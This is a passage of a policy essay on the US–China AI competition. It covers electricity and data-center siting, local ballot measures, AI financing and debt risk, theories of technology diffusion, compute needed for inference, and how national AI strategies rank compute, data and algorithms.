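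Another option is to use the existing grid better. Utilities have to build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so most of the time they have capacity to spare. If data centers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25 percent, the equivalent of switching off for 22 hours, and made the whole cut at those peaks, the grid could supply another 76 gigawatts. Ostrovsky expects American AI data centers to need about 100 gigawatts by 2030 if current trends continue, so the added supply would cover most of that need. He concedes that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy.

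The growth of the largest data centers suggests that power has not yet been a hard limit. Since mid-2024 the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of seven months for computing capacity. In yearly terms:

- Power: 2^(12/10) ≈ 2.3 times
- Compute: 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 times

Dividing one by the other gives a factor of 1.4, which matches Epoch AI's estimate that AI hardware becomes about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year. So even if a country could add no power, it could still increase its compute by about 40 percent a year by replacing old chips with new ones, though that would be a severe slowdown from 3.3-fold growth.

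CSIS and Epoch AI disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because CSIS puts most weight on how quickly a site can get power, and Epoch AI on whether companies can eventually buy enough. Waiting for power can delay a data center by a year or two, or move it to another state, without much changing how many get built by 2030. But that delay matters a great deal to a government whose lead over China is less than a year.

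### China has the opposite problem

In 2000 China generated about a third as much electricity as the United States. By 2024 it generated nearly two and a half times as much, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI centers in 2025 and found that people there took power for granted. In a Fortune article (2025), she called it a "solved problem."

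There is no good like-for-like comparison of how long data centers wait for power in China and the United States. The Carnegie model covers ten countries but not China, though its designers say that Chinese officials can speed up permits and override local opposition in ways that democracies rarely can. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* also reports faster construction in China and puts the cost at about $6 million per megawatt. Epoch AI's American estimate is $14 million per megawatt for everything except computing hardware. The two figures may not cover quite the same things. If they do, a Chinese developer would save $8 billion on a gigawatt site but would still need $30 billion worth of chips, which it may not be able to buy.

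China can't turn most of its advantage in electricity into AI for this reason. Three million H200s would give it more than twice as much compute as any other single source, yet they would need only about 4 gigawatts if they draw as much power as H100s. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that China has enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make.

Abundant power helps a little with poor chips, because a developer can run more of them to make up for their inefficiency. But it still has to get the chips, and Huawei makes only about a twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. Energy would become a much bigger advantage for China if the United States stopped restricting chips or if Huawei solved its manufacturing problems.

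### The November votes

On November 3, 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The data center industry lost all but one. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that 21 of the measures were in Ohio, where five towns, including Granville and Piqua, banned all data centers. Four others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts, enough to power about 12,500 GB200s.

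*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that voters were angry about utility bills and pollution. Trapnell adds noise, water and land to the list. The evidence on bills is mixed. Ostrovsky cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study that found that states with growing electricity demand tended to have lower prices, since more customers share the cost of the grid. But in early 2026 wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76 percent higher than a year earlier, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of that increase to data centers. Some analysts blame the grid operator's forecasts instead.

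A few dozen local votes can't stop the industry, because developers can go to other towns. State policy could matter far more, especially in Texas. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say the 24-month American average comes largely from states like Texas that make building easy. Gina Hinojosa, the state's newly elected governor, called during her campaign for a moratorium on data centers until the legislature could pass restrictions. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, adds that Texas's new US senator, James Talarico, wants the state to end a sales tax exemption for data centers that is projected to cost $3.3 billion.

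The moratorium would probably hurt the industry more than the tax would. In the Carnegie model, losing typical state tax incentives costs an American site about 60 percent as much as a year's delay. That delay would drop the United States from second to fifth of the ten countries, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

Local consent to a data center is harder to get than electricity. A company can buy more electricity from a supplier, but it can only try to win a town's consent, for example by offering tax revenue or paying for its own power lines. Persuading Ohio towns to accept data centers will also be harder for federal officials than keeping chips out of China has been.

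### Where the money comes from

Four American companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital investments in 2026, according to company guidance tallied in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon plans about $220 billion, Google $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. Some of this pays for warehouses and ordinary computing, but AI is the main reason for the growth in spending. Microsoft lowered its figure by $5 billion in October because other companies were late in delivering data center capacity, so for a time it could not spend all the money it had available.

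Chinese companies invest far less. Alibaba plans to spend a little over $53 billion in three years, or about $18 billion a year, which is roughly a tenth of Microsoft's figure for 2026. Alibaba's plan is older, so the gap may have narrowed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say the Chinese government has also put more than $150 billion into the AI supply chain since 2014 and announced up to $47.5 billion more in 2024. Together, these government sums are about what the four American companies spent between July and September 2026.

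Until recently the big American companies could pay for all this out of their earnings. Capital spending by the four plus Oracle was growing by about 70 percent a year and the cash from their businesses by 23 percent, according to The Decoder's summary of an Epoch AI analysis. On those trends, spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's free cash flow (what remains after capital spending) had already fallen to $1.2 billion in the year to March, from about $26 billion a year earlier, according to The Next Web (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised $85 billion by selling shares.

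AI laboratories depend even more on other people's money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a set of data centers for Anthropic, which announced the project when its yearly revenue was under $9 billion. No sensible bank would lend a company that size so much on its own promise. Instead:

1. Investors lend $34.5 billion to a company created for the purpose, which buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
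2. Anthropic's lease payments go toward repaying the loans.
3. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips go into use, covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt.
4. Another $15.2 billion of loans pays for the buildings, with Google partly guaranteeing the rent.

The guarantee makes borrowing much cheaper. Investors accepted 5.75 percent interest on $24 billion of guaranteed debt but wanted 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee. The difference on $24 billion is

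$24 billion × 2.75 percent = $660 million a year

which is more than the electricity bill for the one-gigawatt site. This overstates the value of the guarantee a little, because the holders of the guaranteed debt also get their money back first. It still shows that a change in credit conditions can matter as much to a data center as a doubling of electricity prices.

Epoch AI concludes from the deal that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. The Information's account of a panel with executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda reports the opposite view, that capital has become the main bottleneck. Both views could be right for different companies, since a laboratory backed by Google and Broadcom can borrow on terms that a smaller cloud company may never get.

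### What if the lenders stop?

Anthropic's commitments have since grown to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to a November 2026 securities filing reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that level, it would take 13 years to bring in $895 billion, but it would take less than two if revenue kept growing by 47 percent a quarter, as it just had. Whether Anthropic can cover this spending depends largely on how fast its revenue grows, and lenders have very little history to judge that by.

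In late November, the Bank of England warned that AI debt was adding to risks in the global financial system, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Anthropic deal is circular because Broadcom guarantees the debt of a customer for chips it helps to make. A fall in demand for AI could therefore reduce Broadcom's sales and leave it with the customer's losses at the same time.

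According to S&P Global (2026), companies in such a boom usually keep investing until the return on the next project no longer exceeds the cost of financing it, then cut back for a while. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in late October, investors' fears about five companies' plans to spend up to $828 billion in 2026 helped wipe $1 trillion off the value of large technology stocks.

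A halt in financing would not end the American lead in compute right away, because the chips would still exist. If Anthropic defaulted on its lease, for example, Broadcom could take over the lease or have the chips sold, and somebody else would use them. Compute might get cheaper for universities and small companies.

The lead would shrink over the following years. Suppose the United States has nine times as much compute as China and stops adding any, while China's compute doubles every year. China would catch up in

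log₂(9) ≈ 3.2 years

By then many of the American chips would be near the end of their useful lives. This is a pessimistic case. A crash that severe would probably hurt Chinese companies too, and China can't easily double its compute every year without foreign chips. But Nvidia would have far more chips than American buyers wanted, and it would press even harder for permission to sell them to China. That would make chip controls harder to keep than they are when Nvidia can sell everything it makes to Americans.

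China also relies less on private investors to fund its chip industry, so its spending might fall less in a crash. The US government could lend or buy compute itself, but it has little reason to at present. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments not to subsidize such a profitable industry and to work instead on permits and grid connections, where money alone doesn't solve the problems.

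### Buchanan's grand bargain

In *The AI Grand Bargain*, published in Foreign Affairs five years after Buchanan named the triad, Buchanan and Collins (2025) argue that the American way of developing AI, in which private companies build nearly everything with little government help, is reaching its limits. Tantum Collins worked on technology at the National Security Council from 2023 to 2025, while Buchanan was the White House's special adviser on AI.

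Energy is Buchanan and Collins's main example. They cite an estimate by Anthropic, which Buchanan advises, that American AI will need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. Anthropic admits in its report that experts disagree about the exact figure. The United States added almost no net power between 2005 and 2020. Buchanan and Collins credit the Biden administration, in which both served, with adding more than 100 gigawatts after that, and blame the Trump administration for cutting support for transmission lines.

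If companies can't get power at home, they will build abroad, most likely in the Gulf. A host government unhappy with Washington could then switch off an American data center. War with Iran added another risk in 2026. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a long war would drop the United Arab Emirates from first to sixth in their ranking. They would prefer that the United States spread data centers across allied democracies.

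Buchanan and Collins propose a bargain in which the government would make it faster to build power plants and transmission lines, admit more foreign researchers, and help companies protect their models from spies. They think spies will target trained models and the methods that save compute, which are especially valuable to a country short of chips. In return, companies would help the military and intelligence agencies use AI, teach officials how it works, and let the government test new models for dangerous abilities. They base the bargain on the American railroads of the 1800s, which private companies built while the government arranged the land and set safety rules.

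Buchanan and Collins make the Chinese threat sound slightly worse than it is. They note that China has installed over 90 gigawatts of clean power in a single month, almost double what American AI companies will need in the next several years. But that figure is the maximum output. Solar panels produce nothing at night, while a data center needs power around the clock, so 90 gigawatts of new panels can run far less than 90 gigawatts of data centers.

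Their argument also changes what to do about compute. In 2020 Buchanan wanted to use chips as leverage against China, but nobody can use electricity that way because China generates its own. Adding energy to the triad therefore gives the United States no new leverage against China, though it adds many domestic problems to the policy agenda.

Buchanan and Collins treat private capital as one of the American system's great strengths, but they don't plan for how the government should respond if that capital runs out. Their bargain is also only between the technology companies and the federal government, and doesn't include the voters who banned data centers in Ohio. Buchanan and Collins say that companies, not citizens, should pay for the new power supply. That might satisfy people who worry about their bills, but it offers much less to people who object to the noise, the water use or the turbines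 next door.

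## Can a country lead in the inputs and still fall behind?

A country can have the most compute, the best algorithms and plenty of data, and still get less out of AI than a rival that puts weaker models to better use. The triad covers what goes into making a model, but not how people use it. Countries have lost leads in earlier technologies this way, although it took decades. AI could be different if the first country with very advanced systems can use them to pull further ahead. Running AI also takes chips, so a country short of them may struggle both to train models and to use them widely.

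### Buchanan's three competitions

By late 2025, Buchanan was dividing AI competition with China in a way that gave the triad a much smaller role. He told ChinaTalk that there are three competitions:

- to make the best models
- to spread AI through the world market, including developing countries
- to put AI to use in national security.

He thinks compute helps mainly with the first, where private companies are in charge. A lead in compute gives the United States time, he said, and if the country doesn't use that time, "we get zero points". By that demanding standard, the chip controls he helped to design could work as intended and still achieve nothing, because the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were too slow.

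Buchanan compares AI to the tank, which Britain and France invented during the First World War without working out how best to use it. When Germany invaded France in 1940, it had fewer tanks than its opponents, and many were lighter. But it had learned to concentrate them in fast-moving divisions with radios and air support, and France fell in six weeks. Buchanan is "deathly afraid" that American companies will invent advanced AI and another country will be the first to fight well with it.

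The comparison with tanks supports the argument only up to a point. By 1940 Germany could build its own tanks in large numbers, so it lost little by not having invented them. China can't yet build enough good chips. Germany also had more than 20 years to catch up, while the best Chinese models are less than a year behind. The tank example shows that how countries use their equipment can decide the outcome when they are similarly equipped, but the example is less helpful when one side has far more.

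Buchanan's practical test is how soon government agencies can use a new model after a company releases it, including on classified networks. He wants someone to do for AI what Admiral Hyman Rickover did for nuclear power in the US Navy. He accepts that an intelligence agency should move more slowly than a startup, since lives depend on its work. But he thinks agencies have to redesign their work around AI, as factories once had to be redesigned around engines and electricity, rather than just add a chatbot to the old routine.

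### Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, whose 2018 index scored China and the United States on their AI drivers, has since developed a broader theory of why use matters. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that scholars and policymakers pay too much attention to which country first makes a breakthrough. For general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, he thinks it matters more which country spreads them through its whole economy. The mechanism has four steps:

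1. A general-purpose technology is useful in many industries, but each industry has to adapt it.
2. Adapting it takes large numbers of competent engineers, more than it takes brilliant inventors.
3. A country that trains those engineers, and connects its universities with ordinary companies, adopts the technology sooner and more widely.
4. Modest gains across many industries add up to faster growth than a huge gain in one, and a larger economy can eventually pay for a stronger military.

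Arithmetic shows why the last step is plausible. If an industry that makes up 2 percent of the economy doubles its output with the same workers and materials, the whole economy grows by 2 percent. If the other 98 percent instead produces 5 percent more with the same workers and materials, the whole economy grows by 4.9 percent.

Ding's main American example is how the United States overtook Britain in the decades before the First World War. He attributes this to machine tools, which let manufacturers cut metal precisely enough to make interchangeable parts. American companies used them for guns, sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. By 1907, American industry had roughly twice as much machinery per worker as British or German industry. American colleges had also trained many practical mechanical engineers, and engineers had agreed on standards for things like screw threads. The usual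 explanation is new industries such as chemicals and electrical equipment, but Germany dominated synthetic dyes, and Europe led in much of the underlying science.

This is good evidence that the country with the best laboratories doesn't always gain the most, but weaker evidence that engineers were the cause. The United States also had an enormous home market and cheap natural resources, and its high wages gave factory owners a strong reason to buy machines regardless of what the colleges did.

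Japan is a closer parallel to the triad. In the late 1980s, Japanese companies made about half of the world's chips, and many Americans expected Japan to become the leading economic power. Ding argues that the United States stayed ahead because it trained more software engineers and spread computers more widely. Japan's financial crash in the early 1990s must explain a good deal too. Still, leading the world in chips, a crucial input to computing, did not give Japan a lasting economic lead.

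The theory implies that a government should worry less about keeping the latest breakthrough from rivals and more about training people. It should support applied courses at ordinary colleges as well as elite research, and help companies outside the technology industry adopt AI. On this view, having the best model several months before rivals would hardly matter, because adoption takes decades.

By this standard, Ding is fairly optimistic about the United States. He told The Wire China that it is better than China at spreading important technologies, and ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* summarizes his argument that China does much worse at this than most people assume. That contradicts the common view that America is better at inventing technology and China is better at deploying it. Both interviews predate China's current campaign to spread AI, so they can't be used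 to judge whether it is working.

### What if the first to the frontier wins?

The main objection to Ding is that AI, unlike electricity, may be able to speed up its own development. AI systems already do a growing share of AI research. If they eventually do most of it, the first country to reach that point could improve its models much faster than before.

Suppose the leader is eight months ahead and algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated. Eight months is two thirds of a year, so the lead is worth a factor of

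2.8^(2/3) ≈ 2

If automated research made progress ten times as large each year, the same eight months would be worth

28^(2/3) ≈ 9

The follower would still be eight months behind, but it would face a much more capable opponent. Transformer describes how two related ideas became popular in Washington after ChatGPT. In a "fast takeoff", very advanced AI arrives suddenly, and a "decisive strategic advantage" is a lasting lead for whoever gets there first. Ding's historical cases can't rule this out, because none of the technologies in them could do research.

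A lead might not become permanent, because automated researchers may run short of chips for their experiments, and followers can copy methods or train on a stronger model's answers. The leader also has to deploy its model, which can't defend a network or run a factory until somebody connects it to one. If the Pentagon takes a year to approve a model, an eight-month lead will have expired before any soldier uses the model. So the objection strengthens Buchanan's case for fast adoption, even as it weakens Ding's case for patience.

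How quickly a country adopts AI depends largely on whether AI can help with the adoption. Electric motors couldn't redesign the factories that needed them, but an AI agent might be able to rewrite a company's old software and teach its staff to use the new version, which could shorten adoption from decades to years. It would have more trouble with laws, security clearances and managers who don't want to change.

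American officials have disagreed about how soon human-level AI will arrive. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". That was premature, given that OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on research tasks between March and October 2026. But the belief affects strategy, because an official who expects no sudden takeoff has less reason to deny China chips and more reason to sell American AI everywhere.

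### AI Plus and the American stack

China's main plan for spreading AI is the "AI Plus" initiative, which the State Council (2025), the country's cabinet, announced in August 2025. It covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The Council wants AI used in areas such as crop breeding, medical diagnosis, disaster warnings and elder care. The Council also plans national bases for testing applications, rules that tolerate some failed trials, and government purchasing to create demand. Transformer points out that the document doesn't mention human-level AI or superintelligence.

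The Council's best-known targets are for "new generation smart terminal devices" and AI agents to exceed 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but it did not define what these are percentages of. Its examples of smart devices include phones, computers, cars, home appliances and wearables, so a family could count toward the target by replacing an old phone. A company that gives agents half of its paperwork might count the same, even though it has adopted AI much more deeply.

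China also wants to spread AI abroad. The Council calls AI an "international public good" and promises to help developing countries build their own capabilities, partly through open-source models. In Buchanan's terms, China is using AI Plus to enter the second competition as well as to strengthen its own economy.

The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan gives more weight to the world market. Its stated aim is "global dominance", and David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". The plan also includes faster government purchasing of AI, especially by the Defense Department. MeriTalk reports that the plan called on the Commerce and State departments to work with industry on "full-stack AI export packages" for allies. According to CyberScoop, an executive order then made worldwide adoption of American technologies,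 standards and "governance models" the export program's aim.

A full AI stack is a complete product for a foreign customer. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) lists its components as hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and industry-specific applications. The triad covers roughly the first three, but a customer such as a hospital or tax office mostly cares about the last two.

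Companies submitted 78 applications, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups. Stan (2026) explains in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", and that chosen packages receive faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. The program's name now includes "SI", for "Super Intelligence", though Salesforce's package consists mostly of AI agents and data management for offices. On November 30 the department was due to open a second phase for single deals that don't have to include the whole stack, which should suit customers who already have some of it.

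Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the program could become "a vehicle for green-lighting deals industry would pursue anyway". That possibility makes the program hard to judge. If Salesforce would have sold its agents to the same government without help, its place on the list hasn't spread American AI any further. Another of the administration's deals, with Qatar, covers tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026), but how much influence it brings will depend on how Qatar uses them.

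The United States and China could each succeed at different things. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, describes separate contests over models, computing infrastructure, global standards, and AI in machines such as robots and vehicles. He expects the United States to lead in advanced services and thinks China could gain ground with cheaper models and in factories. He argues that selling China powerful chips makes this split more likely. For everyday jobs such as summarizing documents or answering customers, he thinks the best American and Chinese models already differ only marginally.

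### More code, but not many more releases

Programming is a good place to see the extent to which better AI produces better results, because programmers adopted it early and their work leaves records. One company ordered its developers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of them and counted their pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. The number per developer roughly doubled, and the share the company later reversed did not rise.

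The extra output was expensive. Over a period when pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold, spending on AI tools rose more than tenfold for each pull request. Spending per developer must therefore have risen more than

1.7 × 10 = 17-fold

even without counting one of the tools. The average pull request also drew at least 40 percent more review comments after the order, by the study's estimate, so some of the work moved from writing code to checking it.

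He and colleagues found that most of the gain was associated with how much each developer had used AI, and that the order explained only a little more. This matters for governments with adoption targets, because people may need practice more than instructions. However, the order may have led many developers to practice, and the most productive ones may also have chosen to use AI more.

Many steps separate a pull request from software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared AI users with similar non-users among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits, the individual changes that developers save, by 40 percent. Adding interactive agents brought the total gain to 140 percent, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180 percent. But MIT Sloan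 reports that these developers started only 50 percent more projects and made only 30 percent more releases. More new apps reached the app stores, but total use did not increase.

Demirer and colleagues blame the human steps in between, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which makes them strong complements. The formula that Whitfill and Wu applied to research shows what this means. Suppose coding and human work matter equally, coding rises 2.8-fold (the 180 percent gain), and human work stays the same. Releases then rise to

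[½ × 2.8^(−3) + ½ × 1^(−3)]^(−1/3) ≈ 1.24 times

their old level. Even unlimited coding would raise them by only 26 percent. This is close to the 30 percent that the study found, though the agreement is no independent check, since the elasticity comes from the same study.

These results may understate the benefits of AI. Quartz (2026) notes that the study leaves out companies' internal software, that code can take months to become a release, and that autonomous agents were new when the researchers collected their data. Flat app use is also weak evidence against a benefit, because people have only so many hours to spend on their phones. And if AI learns to review and test code, the human bottleneck will shrink. For now, though, a country can't assume that using AI to write three times as much code will triple its output of useful software.

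### Using AI takes chips too

Inference takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, a third as many as training. DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, so each token takes

2 × (3.7 × 10^10) = 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. If it manages a tenth of that in practice, it can process about 230 million tokens a day. The number of people this serves depends on what they are doing. The token counts below are only illustrative:

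| Use | Tokens per person per day | People served by one H100 | H100s needed for 100 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few questions to a chatbot | 10,000 | 23,000 | 4,300 |
| An agent that works all day | 10 million | 23 | 4.3 million |

On these assumptions, China could give all 1.4 billion of its people a chatbot with about 61,000 H100s, which is less computing power than Huawei's campus at Horinger has. Giving agents to 100 million workers would take 4.3 million H100s, about two and a half times the combined computing power of all the Ascend 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026 and China's foreign cloud capacity, even if none of it were used for training. The real figures could easily be several times higher or lower, since they depend on the size of the model and how busy the chips are. The thousandfold difference per user between chatbots and agents depends only on the number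 of tokens.

So a shortage of chips shouldn't stop China from reaching its AI Plus targets if phones with chatbots count, but it could stop China from using agents widely enough to change how its companies work. Kahl similarly argues that the American advantage in compute lets American companies handle the enormous amount of computation needed to answer customers' requests, as well as train larger models.

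The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips could make this worse for China. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says its main concern is the training of advanced models. But it exempted only commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers. So a Chinese company that wants to rent a large cluster abroad to run agents for its customers faces the same limit as one that wants to train a model.

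China has some ways around the problem. Its companies can use smaller models for routine work and run them on Huawei's chips, as DeepSeek has begun to do. Open-weight models are particularly useful abroad, because a bank in Brazil that downloads one supplies its own chips. China can therefore spread its models worldwide with very little compute of its own, although it earns less than it would by running them for paying customers.

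At home, a Chinese company has to divide its chips between serving users and training its next model. If it favors training, it has fewer customers to pay for the work, and if it favors users, its next model comes later.

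## How do other national strategies divide AI?

China's current five-year plan divides AI into almost the same three inputs as Buchanan. Most other governments use longer lists that add skills, adoption or regulation, but nearly all now begin with compute. That order is questionable for a country that will never train a frontier model. Such a country mainly needs reliable access to models made elsewhere and people who can use them.

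### Talent at the top of the stack

*Artificial Intelligence in Context*, part of the 2021 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), describes AI as a stack of six connected elements: talent, data, hardware, algorithms, applications and integration. The commission called talent "the most essential requirement" because people create and manage the other elements.

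Applications turn a model's answers into something useful for a particular job. Integration fits the whole system into what an organization already has, such as its data, old equipment and way of making decisions. The commission warned that people have usually underestimated this work.

The war with Iran in 2026 shows why integration deserves a place on the list. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, a paper for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, describes the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which ran on Anthropic's Claude and software from the data company Palantir. It helped American planners select over 1,000 targets in 24 hours. At its peak the system used roughly 20 billion tokens a day. A model like DeepSeek V3, at the 230 million tokens a day per chip estimated earlier, would need

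20 billion / 230 million ≈ 87 H100s

Claude may well use several times as much compute per token, but even a thousand chips is a small number for a large military. Connecting the model to the military's data and to the officers who plan strikes was presumably harder.

Digital Watch's *US National Security Commission on AI releases final report* describes the commission's four pillars for immediate action, which include leadership, talent and hardware. For hardware, the commission wanted more chip factories in the United States and a two-generation lead over China. Data and algorithms are among the elements in the commission's AI stack, but neither got its own pillar.

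### China's three elements

Chinese engineers and officials have long called data, algorithms and computing power the "three elements" of AI. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, has a chapter on them, titled "Strengthened Efficient Supply of Computing Power, Algorithms, and Data" in Euclera's English translation. The phrase follows a call by the Communist Party's Central Committee in October 2025, according to *Fact Check*, an article in the state magazine Beijing Review.

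The Chinese text, as printed in Hubei Daily (2026), has one section on each:

- **Computing power.** The plan calls for clusters of computing facilities at national hubs and a study of whether to build extremely large ones. Local governments can buy or lease computing services, and small companies should pay less for them. China should also develop hardware and software that it controls itself.
- **Algorithms.** Researchers should improve the design of models and find more efficient ways to train and run them. They should also explore paths to artificial general intelligence, a goal missing from the "AI Plus" plan.
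- **Data.** The government will keep a single national ledger of data resources, open up more public records, and build datasets for fields such as energy, manufacturing and health. It also plans rules on the reasonable use of training data.

Engineers in both countries already divided AI this way, so the plan's resemblance to Buchanan's paper doesn't mean that Chinese planners borrowed from it. Other chapters of the plan cover much that the triad leaves out. The preceding chapter covers talent, education and science, and the next two cover adoption and regulation. Electricity is covered in the section on computing power, which includes a call to plan data centers and clean power together.

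Compute comes first even though China has too little of it. The introduction to this part of the plan lists the country's advantages as abundant data, a complete industrial base and a wide range of uses for AI. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford collection of expert comments, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China reads the plan as a response to American export controls. She thinks it aims to get more out of the hardware China already has, partly through a national network that pools compute and sends jobs to wherever there is spare capacity.

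As a hypothetical example, if the average chip is busy 40 percent of the time and better scheduling raises that to 60 percent, China gets 50 percent more compute without obtaining any new chips. Better scheduling helps most with running models, because a user's question can go to any site with spare capacity. It helps much less with training a very large model, because the chips used for training need fast connections to one another.

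### Compute comes first almost everywhere

Data was more prominent in the first wave of national strategies. *Strategic AI Governance* (Tjondronegoro, 2024) compared documents that 14 countries published between 2017 and 2021, and sorted their proposals under education, partnership, infrastructure and community. All 14 countries gave data the same importance as AI itself. Newer plans still have a section on data, but it usually comes after the one on compute.

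The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 has five parts: computing infrastructure, data, algorithms and adoption, skills, and simpler rules. The first three are the triad, with adoption added to algorithms. The Commission's most expensive proposal was to build up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. OpenAI's Abilene site was running roughly that many by the end of 2025.

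The British government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan three months before the European one. Its 50 recommendations cover what the plan calls foundations (compute, data, talent and regulation), then adoption, then support for British AI companies. The plan proposed a 20-fold increase in public research compute by 2030 and "AI Growth Zones", where data centers would get planning permission and power more easily.

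The IndiaAI Mission, which the Indian cabinet approved in March 2024, has seven parts, and its budget shows how unequal they are. Of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years, the cabinet assigned:

- 44 percent to compute, with a target of at least 10,000 graphics chips
- 19 percent to developing Indian models
- 19 percent to financing startups
- 9 percent to skills
- 7 percent to applications
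- 2 percent to a platform for datasets
- 0.2 percent to safety.

India planned to spend over 20 times as much on compute as on datasets. Chips are expensive and a website that hosts public data is fairly cheap, so the ratio doesn't prove that compute is 20 times as important. But India's priorities are easier to see in the budget than in the list of seven pillars.

Canada has a separate strategy for compute, the Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, with up to C$2 billion in funding. Its wider AI strategy also includes research and skills.

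| List | What it names | Lever it puts first |
|---|---|---|
| AI triad, 2020 | Computing power, data, algorithms | None in the CSET paper; limits on chipmaking equipment in Buchanan's Foreign Affairs essay |
| NSCAI, 2021 | Talent, data, hardware, algorithms, applications, integration | Recruiting and training technical staff |
| China's 15th Five-Year Plan, chapter 12 | Computing power, algorithms, data | Computing hubs and a national system for sharing compute |
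| EU AI Continent Action Plan | Compute, data, algorithms and adoption, skills, simpler rules | Funding for very large computing sites |
| UK AI Opportunities Action Plan | Compute, data, talent, regulation, adoption, British AI companies | Public compute and AI Growth Zones |
| IndiaAI Mission | Compute, models, datasets, applications, skills, startup finance, safety | Subsidized access to chips |
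| Canada's compute and AI strategies | Compute, research and talent, education and skills | Public spending on computing facilities in Canada |

All five governments with recent plans begin with compute, though their circumstances differ greatly. China can't buy the chips it wants, while India can but has much less money than the American companies. One likely reason they all start with compute is that a minister can announce a number of chips, buy them within a year or two and show people the finished data centre. This is much harder to do with better data or more capable hospital managers.

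Lisa Strug, who directs the Data Sciences Institute at the University of Toronto, argues that Canada has made this mistake. She welcomes the new computers but says that more of them won't fix low adoption by companies, outdated government systems or public records that researchers can't easily link. She also says the compute strategy defines talent too narrowly, because it focuses mostly on people who build models and barely mentions those who collect, clean and interpret data. Without more of these people, Canada's new machines may sit partly idle or mainly serve organizations that could already train large models.

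Strug's institute trains data scientists, so it would benefit from the policy she recommends. She also cites a Deloitte finding that Canada has the highest concentration of AI talent in the G7 group of rich democracies, which could weaken her case. If Canada has plenty of people and too few chips, buying chips looks sensible. Her case is stronger for companies and public agencies than for AI laboratories. For example, a hospital that can't link its own patient records will gain very little from a national supercomputer, even if many machine learning researchers live nearby.

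### Financing the triad in poorer countries

The most thorough attempt to turn the triad into a spending plan comes from Oxford. Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026), in *Financing the AI Triad*, ask how low- and lower-middle-income countries could pay for all three inputs. They take the list from Buchanan and from Sastry and colleagues, and divide the development of each input into three stages:

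| | Foundation | Enhancement | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Basic collection and storage | Better quality | Linked systems |
| Algorithms | Basic research | Applied research and prototypes | Commercial products |
| Compute | National data centers or first access to computing | More efficient use | Larger and more specialized systems |
| Main source of money | Government loans and grants | A mix of public and private money, or payment by results | Private investors and commercial loans |

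The stages matter because few private investors will pay for a national data archive that earns nothing. They may become interested once there is a product to sell.

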